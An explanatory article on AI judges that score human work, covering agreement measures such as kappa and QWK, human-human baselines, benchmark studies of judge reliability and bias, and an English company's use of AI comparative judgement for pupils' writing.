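# AI judges of human work and how they are checked against human judgement

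## What an AI judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

An AI judge is a model that scores, ranks or chooses between pieces of work. In most current uses it is a large language model with written instructions, and it judges work by people, such as school essays, research papers, job applications or software. Having people judge such work is slow and expensive, which is the main reason for giving part of the task to a model. Before anyone relies on the model's scores, someone has to compare them with people's judgements. Much of the research on AI judges is about how to make that comparison and what it proves.

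If a teacher and a language model mark an essay using the same criteria and both give it 4 out of 6, their agreement is weak evidence of how well the model will mark the next essay, which no teacher will read. If most of the essays are worth a 4, a program that gave every essay a 4 would have matched the teacher too. For better evidence, a school would need a few hundred essays marked by both the teacher and the model, and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance matches. It would also need a second teacher's marks on the same essays, to find out how closely two teachers agree, and some reason to think that all the marks, including the teachers', reflect the quality of the writing.

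### The parts of a judge

An AI judge takes a submission and a set of instructions and returns an output. The instructions usually contain a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. In a typical set-up, Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gave two small language models a rubric that listed correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity, and respect for any constraints on the writing. The rubric also defined each score band, from 0–20 to 81–100, and each model had to return a single whole number. Other rubrics break the judgement into separate yes-or-no criteria, and some let the judge answer that the submission doesn't contain enough to assess a criterion.

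A judge can mark one piece of work on a scale (absolute scoring) or choose the better of two pieces (pairwise comparison). An absolute score can be compared directly with a pass mark, but it is only useful if the judge applies the same standard to every essay. Pairwise comparison doesn't need a fixed standard, but it produces only an order, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 essays. In practice, organisers collect choices for a fraction of the pairs and use a statistical model to turn them into a scale.

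### From counting commas to following instructions

Machine marking of essays is about half a century older than the language models that now do it. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Ellis Page described the first trials of Project Essay Grade, which began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Clerks typed 272 essays by school students onto punched cards. A program measured thirty features of each essay, including the number of commas and prepositions, the average word length and whether the essay had a title. Regression then gave the weights for these features that best reproduced the marks of four teachers. Page used "trins" (from intrinsic) for the qualities a teacher cares about, such as apt choice of words, and "proxes" (from approximation) for the measurable features that stand in for them.

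The weighted proxes correlated with the teachers' marks at 0.71, where 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Essay length carried the largest weight. Page then ran the program on 138 essays that had not been used to set the weights. He published the correlations among four teachers and the computer, labelled A to E, and asked readers which one was the computer. All the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.61, and Page considered the five indistinguishable for practical purposes.

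Later systems kept the method and improved the features. The best known is e-rater, which the American testing organisation ETS has run since 1999. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that e-rater extracts measures of grammar, usage, style and organisation and combines them by regression. These systems learn from essays that people have already scored, and they tend to do well on the essay topics in their training data and less well on others. A language model needs no scored essays, so anyone who can write instructions can have a working judge within minutes. The older procedure had the advantage that developers had to collect human marks and fit the system to them, whereas comparing a language model's scores with people's is a separate step that users can skip.

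### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the number of identical judgements divided by the number of submissions. Its weakness shows whenever one verdict is much more common than the other, because two markers who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share that would arise if each marker kept the same pass rate but gave passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

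Suppose a teacher and an AI judge each pass 90 of 100 essays:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Teacher fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the teacher agree on 82 passes and 2 fails, so pₒ is 0.84. By chance, both would pass an essay with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The low figure is fair because the judge passed eight of the ten essays that the teacher failed. A program that passed every essay would reach 90% agreement, six points more than this judge, but its kappa would be 0.

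Kappas from different collections of work are hard to compare, because kappa depends on the mix of work that the markers received. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case in which two examiners gave yes-or-no ratings to 60 eyes and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Almost all the agreed ratings were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. If the same 53 agreements had been split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would have been 0.77.

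Kappa also doesn't distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that swapping the two kinds of error in such a table leaves both percent agreement and kappa unchanged. A judge that wrongly fails fifteen essays can get the same figure as one that wrongly passes fifteen, though the difference matters to students. They recommend publishing the table's four counts. Their survey of 24 papers on AI judges also found that researchers almost never explain their treatment of ties, refusals and "cannot assess" verdicts as a deliberate choice. When researchers drop the cases on which a judge abstained, they measure its performance only on the cases it decided.

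Marks on a scale need a measure that treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of submissions to which the person gave mark i and the judge mark j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and k is the number of marks on the scale. A disagreement of three marks counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. QWK is the usual measure in essay scoring, and *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave it priority in reviewing 65 studies of language models as essay markers. The reported values ran from 0.00 to 0.97, with most above 0.30. Many of those studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models, but the spread is too wide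 to be explained by the models' age alone. The studies also used different essays, rubrics and instructions, so a single number for how well language models mark essays would not mean much.

Rank correlation ignores the marks and looks only at the order. Spearman's version takes the difference d between the two ranks of each of n submissions. Kendall's version counts the pairs that both markers put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D). When there are no ties,

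ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) and τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A Kendall's tau of 0.6, for instance, means that the two markers order 80% of the pairs the same way.

A judge can have a perfect correlation with a teacher and never give the same mark. If the teacher gives four essays 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is 1, percent agreement is zero and QWK is 0.38. This judge would work well for awarding a prize to the best essay, but if the pass mark were 3, it would fail two students whom the teacher passed. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) found that the difference matters with real judges. In that study, 54 language models scored AI-written answers against known correct ones, and 36 of them correlated with human scores at 0.80 or more. Nine of those 36 fell short on a second test, which used kappa to check whether the model agreed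 with people about as closely as people agreed with each other.

### Human-human agreement as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.6 may be poor for checking whether an answer names the right city but excellent for judging an essay. Researchers often attach labels to ranges of kappa, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, but these conventions ignore how hard the task is. Agreement between human judges on the same task gives a benchmark that reflects its difficulty. Education Week (1995) reported an estimate by Page and a fellow researcher, Nancy Peterson, that two human markers of the same essay usually correlate at about 0.50 or 0.60. To reach a correlation of 0.9 with a single teacher, an AI judge would have to predict that teacher's marks far better than a colleague can.

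An AI judge's agreement with people can be fairly compared with people's agreement with each other only if both are measured on the same items and in the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, meets this condition. Six people and an AI judge labelled 90 responses for violations of a rubric. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). With only 90 responses, that difference is too small to support a firm conclusion. *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from Arize, which sells evaluation software, puts the margin of error for percent agreement at roughly ten points either way with 100 items and five with 400. Rare verdicts require even larger samples, because if one essay in twenty deserves to fail, a sample of 200 contains only about ten failures.

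An AI judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although human-human agreement is commonly treated as the highest score a judge could reach. Suppose half of all essays deserve to pass, and two teachers each reach the right verdict on 80% of them, erring independently. They agree when both are right (64%) or both wrong (4%), so on 68% of essays, which gives a kappa of 0.36. A judge that was always right would agree with each teacher on 80%, a kappa of 0.60. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. A simple model trained on the noisy labels of two simulated annotators agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. The model could average out their noise because it had the information that the annotators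 were using; a model that lacks enough of that information falls below human-human agreement. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems that had exceeded human-human agreement.

Four of the models that Han and colleagues tested also agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813 against 0.801 between people. Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent" and leave open whether that is good. Such a judge may be closer to the standard that all the annotators had in mind, or it may be missing distinctions that some of them rightly drew, and the kappa would be the same either way.

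### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated judgements of the same work give the same result. Validity is whether a score measures the quality its users want to measure. A judge that only counts words is perfectly reliable, because the count never changes, but it is nearly worthless as a measure of writing. Even so, length alone correlated with the teachers' marks at 0.32 in Page's data, so such a judge would not look worthless in a comparison with people.

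Tiwari compared two judges' consistency across repeated runs with their agreement with people. Nine people scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak early language model, and each judge scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and were on average 23 points too high out of 100. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score each time for 92.3% of the answers, and its correlation with people was 0.340. Disagreement among the people cannot explain these low correlations, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967. A user who tested either judge only by rerunning it would have missed its weak agreement with people. Both judges are small models from 2024, so these results don't show how large the gap between consistency and agreement would be for stronger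 models.

Agreement among several AI judges can be misread in the same way. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, three AI judges agreed with one another more closely than three people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 compared with 0.69. This statistic is related to kappa but handles more than two markers. The correlation between one judge and one person was only about 0.65, compared with 0.83 between two judges. Models that learned from similar text may well share habits, which would raise their agreement whether or not those habits are good.

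Close agreement with people does not fully establish that an AI judge measures what it is meant to measure. Les Perelman of MIT has made this argument against automated essay scoring for years. Its advocates first defended it by showing that it reproduced human marks, but Perelman argues in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that this defence proved insufficient. A widely publicised 2012 study claimed that machines scored essays as accurately as human readers. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) mainly objects that the study never defined writing ability and that half of its "essays" were single paragraphs.

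Page's own program shows why the objection is reasonable. It largely ignored word order. It could match teachers because long and varied words tend to go with good writing in essays by students who had never heard of the program. That link weakens once students know what earns marks. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) lists tactics that students have tried on later systems, including repeating whole paragraphs and swapping plain words for fancier ones. An agreement figure from before students adopted such tactics would be out of date.

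### What serves as the reference judgement

An AI judge is compared with a reference judgement, which can be one person's mark, a consensus of several people, or a later outcome. One person's mark is the easiest to collect. Comparing the AI judge with it tests whether the judge can reproduce that person's marking, including any quirks and careless mistakes.

A consensus mark, whether an average, a majority vote or the result of a discussion, removes much of the noise in individual marks. If different markers' scores correlate at 0.55, a standard formula puts the reliability of an average of two marks at about 0.71 and of four at about 0.83. Because every extra marker costs money, organisations often collect consensus marks for only a small sample of the work. They can also use that sample to correct the AI judge's scores on the rest.

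How well an AI judge appears to perform can depend on whether it is compared with one expert or with a consensus. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an AI judge to classify how models respond when a user disputes their claims. On the hardest question, which of four things had happened to the original claim, the judge agreed with one expert at a kappa of 0.52, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.54. By this usual measure, the judge was about as good as a second expert, and the paper concludes that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself. Yet when both experts gave the same answer, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. On the other questions, it matched them in 84 to 96% of such cases, and merging the four categories into "kept" and "dropped" raised the figure for the hardest question to 85.2%. The judge could evidently tell whether a claim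 had been kept, but it drew the finer distinctions differently from both experts, which was not apparent from the two similar kappas.

A consensus can also hide disagreements that are more than noise. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a 1961 study in which 53 readers, including academics, lawyers, editors and business executives, sorted 300 student essays by merit without being given a definition of merit. The readers fell into five groups, which cared most about ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. The average of all 53 readers' judgements may reflect a standard that none of them held. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, criticises the usual practice of treating such differences as error to be minimised, because it assumes a single right answer.

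Scores can also be checked against later outcomes instead of markers' opinions. A university can check whether students with high marks did well in the next course, and an employer can check whether the people it hired did the job well. This tests whether a score predicts what the judging was for. Human markers' scores may predict it poorly, so an AI judge could often disagree with them and still predict better. But outcomes arrive late, depend on much besides the work, and are often missing for everyone who was turned down. An employer, for example, seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

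## Public benchmarks that compare AI judges with human labels

Researchers publish collections of human judgements that anyone can use to test an AI judge. Each benchmark contains a set of items (single texts or pairs of texts) and a human label for each item. Testers run the judge on the same items and measure how well its verdicts agree with the labels, using a statistic such as kappa.

Benchmarks differ in where their labels come from. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which draws on several collections, separates data labelled with a person's preference between two answers from data where the benchmark itself supplies the right choice, for instance because only one answer is correct. A judge that matches people's preferences may still be poor at telling a correct answer from a wrong one.

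### JUDGE-BENCH

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, the broadest early comparison, with more than 70,000 items from 20 existing datasets. They gave 11 language models the human labellers' original instructions where these were available. They measured agreement with kappa for yes-or-no and other categorical labels, and with Spearman's rank correlation for ratings on a scale.

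GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50, but its scores varied widely. Its kappa was 0.84 on one set of comparisons about instruction following and −0.24, which is worse than chance, on a set of judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations. Some of the poor results on safety reflect refusals, because the researchers replaced missing verdicts with random ones. How hard the tasks are for people does not explain the rest of the variation. On one set of yes-or-no judgements about dialogue, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.05, while individual people agreed with the pooled human label at 0.58.

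Bavaresco and colleagues found that reliability depended on three things:

- **The property judged.** Models did fairly well on whether a sentence was acceptable and how wordy a text was, and badly on how engaging it was. No model was best on every property.
- **The labellers' expertise.** On rating scales, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest, as speculation, that non-experts and models both rely on surface features.
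- **Who wrote the text.** Every model agreed with people better on human-written text than on model-written text.

The result on expertise suggests that a judge tested only against cheap crowd labels may not be a reliable substitute for specialists. The result on authorship is less encouraging for judging people's work than it sounds, because the human-written items mostly raised questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical or a message toxic, which are easier to settle than whether an essay is good.

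### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran a much larger comparison in March and April 2026, with 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. They used three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which experts chose the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. JudgeBench, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH, has 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

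The researchers tested each judge with up to three protocols. In the agreement protocol, the judge gave one verdict per item, which they compared with the label. In the consistency protocol, it judged every item three to five times, with the answers in both orders. For the bias audit, they also used both orders and looked at the answers' lengths.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The test is to show the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. A judge that ignores order should pick the first-placed answer half the time, so the researchers measured the bias as how far that share was from half. They also counted the pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. Order can also distort a benchmark's scores. The standard loading script for RewardBench put every chosen answer first, so a program that always picked the first answer would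 have got a perfect score. Norman and colleagues shuffled the pairs to prevent this.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. It was measured as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers.

The results for six of the judges show most of what they found:

| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Order bias |
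|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.192 |

Exact match, a form of percent agreement, was far above kappa for every judge. The gap ran from 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench and averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it on MT-Bench. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, an exact match of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the actual kappas were around 0.5. Ties probably account for much of the difference. Exact match leaves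 out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so a judge that rarely declares a tie loses agreement only on kappa. An advertised "85% agreement" may therefore leave out the closest cases.

The judges' ranking depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks. One reason is that all 21 kappas on MT-Bench were between 0.38 and 0.51, so a small difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also test different abilities, and a model whose choices among chatbot answers match people's may be unable to spot a faulty proof.

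Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had near-perfect test–retest reliability (0.992 and 0.988) but strong order bias. Qwen 3 8B scored highest of all the judges on both measures. Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, which rerunning the judge cannot do. On JudgeBench, the swap changed 37% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts. Newer models did not always have less order bias. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both had more than GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

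Length bias was tiny, with a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length bias. Longer answers are also sometimes better, and a correlation cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. A cleaner test is to pad an answer without changing its content and check whether the score changes.

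Based on these results, Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa beside exact match, swap the order of answers, repeat the judgements at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks with different types of label. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, they want proof that order bias is below 0.10. These checks take little effort, but they do not replace human marks on the kind of work the judge will assess, which Bavaresco and colleagues advise collecting. The 2026 results may understate how well some models judge, because the researchers switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison fair.

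### Whether a judge's agreement looks human

The kappa test in Judge's Verdict, which Han and colleagues ran on 54 models, is meant to show whether an AI judge would stand out in a group of human markers. Three experts had scored the same 1,994 answers as the judge, and the researchers expressed the difference in agreement as a z-score:

z = (judge's average kappa with the experts − experts' average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the experts' kappas

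They call a judge human-like if z is between −1 and 1. Twenty-three models met this test, and four "super-consistent" models scored above 1, making a top tier of 27. The size of this tier depends a good deal on the cut-off. A limit of 0.5 would have left 18 models, and a limit of 1.96 would have admitted 33. The standard deviation is also calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three experts.

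Other claims of human-level judging come from an uneven comparison, in which the AI is compared with the median of several people's ratings and the people are compared with one another. A median is easier to match than one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a test on 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change to their code. Six volunteers had rated how well each message gave the reason for the change. GPT-4 agreed with the median of their ratings at 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the volunteers agreed with one another at 0.69. When the paper compared each volunteer with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.78, so GPT-4 no longer looked better than a person.

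Looking only at the items on which people disagree can mislead in a similar way, because that selection guarantees low agreement among them. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to beat the human raters at judging content. But when He and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with a human rater, the human seemed to beat the other raters by an even wider margin.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from elsewhere. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better than the alternatives. To correct for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) took the score a judge gave its own answer and subtracted a reference score pooled from several other strong models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead used problems with checkable answers, and found that in many of the cases where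 judges preferred their own answers, those answers were better. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on problems they were bad at solving.

Even that may not be favouritism. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, and it will sometimes land on its own wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. On the same problem, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much less often the judge chose it:

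self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

They repeated four earlier studies with this control. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the effect the original method measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading-comprehension test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of winning, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some self-preference remains, but much less than earlier studies reported.

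Telling AI judges who produced a piece of work can change their scores even when actual authorship has little effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list and then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote nothing, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either their own or another language model's. Scores averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges shifted in the same direction. Hiding the author's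 identity prevents this effect, but it would not prevent a preference for AI-written style, for example in job applications.

### How bias is represented inside a judge

These tests measure only a judge's scores. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, also examined the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made altered versions with the same content. Some versions carried a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful, or unhelpful. Others had a few extra phrases, an academic-looking citation, a claim about which model had written the answer, or a remark about the author's social group.

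Seven judges scored the answers out of 10. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while favourable cues had much less effect. A note that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points. Padding the answers, the cleaner test of length bias, raised the same model's scores by 0.04 to 0.32 points, depending on the benchmark.

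Xu and colleagues then compared activations for the plain and altered answers in three fairly small open models. The activations for plain answers lay close together, and each type of cue shifted them in a distinct way. In one of the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has thousands of dimensions, three to five directions were enough to describe the shift for each type. To test whether the shift affected the score, the researchers added it to the activations for a plain answer, and the score fell as if the cue had been in the text. Subtracting the shift from an altered answer's activations restored most of the lost score. Random shifts of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect.

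A simple classifier based on the same directions predicted which answers would unfairly lose at least a point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not been trained on. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The experiments show that these shifts are enough to change a score, though cues may also affect scores in other ways. They did not cover order bias or self-preference. Users of most commercial judges have no access to the activations.

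### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge's own knowledge limits what it can assess. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference solutions. Experts graded 1,200 model-written answers to these questions and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Some of the models that wrote answers also acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

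When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, its kappa with the experts was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. With a human-written reference answer, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. When the reference was GPT-4o's own answer, kappa on the questions it had got wrong fell from 0.30 to 0.16. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

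A reference's usefulness depends mainly on whether it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's human-checked answers, and 0.46 with no reference. It was 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the GPT-4-written references that MT-Bench supplies for the 40 questions and found 15 of them incorrect or inconsistent.

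These judges are old, and current models can answer many more of the questions. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues report kappas of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests how much that helps. Judges will presumably still have the same trouble with harder questions.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges tended to rely on what they had learned in training when the reference answer contradicted it. This helps when the reference is mistaken, but can lead to wrong marks when it is right. Missing information also causes errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looked for unsupported statements in answers based on a source document. They marked 73 to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong when they did not have the document, and 25 to 57% when they did. An examiner can give the judge the right answer to a chemistry question, but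 a letter of application or an essay about a poem has no single correct version.

### What model-written benchmarks leave unknown

Models wrote most or all of the answers in MT-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench, Judge's Verdict and *No Free Labels*, so good results on them do not show how well a judge assesses people's work. Model-written answers are usually fluent and correctly spelled, but a pupil's essay may have a good argument and terrible spelling, and the judge has to give each its proper weight. Most of these benchmarks use pairwise comparison, while a school or an employer often needs absolute scores. A fixed set of answers also cannot show what happens once students and applicants adapt their work to the judge.

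The few benchmarks with human work give mixed results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes students' chemistry answers and essays by learners of English. On chemistry, where each criterion was whether an answer contained a particular point, three inexpensive language models from 2026 matched the teaching assistants' verdicts 76 to 79% of the time. On the essays, the models matched the human label only 14 to 30% of the time and mostly marked too low. A human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time. The rubric may explain some of the models' disagreement, since the human raters had their own instructions. An organisation could also correct marks that were too low by a consistent amount. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted marks and writes no text, also reached 51% on the essays.

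A second AI judge is a weak safeguard against such errors. Across all nine sets of items that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the language models also made 96% of the most confident mistakes of Jev, another judge of the Decider's type. If their mistakes had been independent of Jev's, they would have coincided about half the time.

He and colleagues tested more powerful models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on the human-written commit messages. When the models rated how well a message explained the reason for a change, their agreement with the volunteers' median was 0.60 to 0.64, below the single volunteer's 0.78 and the older GPT-4's 0.75. When they rated how well it described the change, agreement was 0.45 to 0.54, above GPT-4's 0.41 but below the human 0.65. The same three models did poorly at rating the readability of real code, with agreement of 0.17 to 0.19 against 0.40 for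 a person. Two systems that combine ratings from several AI agents did about as well as people on that task, although they ran on a smaller model. He and colleagues reused instructions written for older judges, so the three models might do better with instructions written for them.

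## Comparing pupils' writing in English schools

English schools have to assess thousands of handwritten stories by ten-year-olds, a kind of writing that few public benchmarks contain. For about ten years, the company No More Marking has sold schools a method called comparative judgement, in which teachers compare two pieces of writing on a screen and choose the better one, without giving either a mark. A statistical model turns the choices into a score for every piece. Since 2025, schools have been able to give most of the choices to a language model. In June 2026, No More Marking told parents that it had assessed about 500,000 pieces of writing with a mix of AI and human judges.

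### From choices to scores

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed comparative judgement in the 1920s. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* (2023), from the English exam board's policy team, explains it with his example that people rarely guess a person's height correctly but can nearly always tell which of two people is taller.

For a class of 30, No More Marking's *How long does it take to assess one class’s essays* recommends ten comparisons per essay, or 300 in total. Each comparison involves two essays, so every essay appears about 20 times. Simply counting wins would be unfair to an essay that happened to meet strong opponents. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each essay a number for its quality. If essays A and B have qualities a and b, then

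P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two essays of equal quality each have a 50% chance of winning. A 1-unit gap in quality gives the better essay a 73% chance, and a 2-unit gap gives it 88%. Hamilton (2021) notes in *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* that education researchers treat this model as a form of the Rasch model, which they also use to estimate pupils' ability from their answers to test questions.

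Suppose judges compare three essays, ten times for each pair. A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times, and A beats C nine times:

| Essay | Wins out of 20 | Estimated quality | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0.97 | 540 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| C | 4 | −0.97 | 460 |

To find the qualities, a computer can start by setting all three to 0, which predicts ten wins each. A actually won 16, so the computer raises A's quality, lowers C's, and keeps adjusting them until the predicted wins match the real ones. With the qualities in the table, A should win 7.3 of its ten comparisons with B and 8.7 of its ten with C, which makes 16. Finally, the computer converts the qualities to a more convenient scale, here by multiplying by about 41 and adding 500. The company's own scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40.

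The model can also rank essays that no one has compared directly with each other. If the judges had never compared A with C, the two essays' results against B would still imply that A had an 84% chance of beating C. A class therefore needs only 300 comparisons instead of all 435 possible pairs. The same method makes a national assessment possible.

The scores show only how essays compare with one another. No More Marking links its national assessments so that results can be compared between schools and over time, as its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains. A school that runs its own assessment still has to decide where to set its grade boundaries on the scale.

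### Why the company stopped asking for marks

No More Marking first tried absolute scoring. It asked a language model to mark each piece of writing and compared the results with the average mark from a large group of teachers. The two often agreed, but No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that they disagreed in a significant minority of cases, and that the model's mark was baffling in some of these. The model's marks were also poor predictors of how the same pupils did in other writing assessments. According to No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, the correlation was 0.5, while human comparative judgement routinely reached 0.7 or more. Universities have had similar trouble with absolute scoring. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* describes trials in which AI and human markers chose the same degree band only 35 to 63% of the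 time.

Switching to comparisons did not solve the problem at once. In January 2025, No More Marking's *Superintelligent judges* reported a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 398 comparisons among 48 stories by ten-year-olds. Reversing the order of the stories changed 23% of the decisions. Human judges have little of this bias, choosing the script on the left in 51% of the 37 million decisions in the company's database. Sentences planted in the stories could also sway the model. The company concluded that language models could not yet judge without people.

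A few months later, No More Marking was running a trial in which the AI judged every pair of essays twice, once in each order, to cancel out position bias. If an essay wins only when it comes second, it gets one win and one loss, and the model treats the pair as close. In *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), the company attributes its progress more to the falling price of standard models than to better models, because low prices let it have each piece of writing judged many times.

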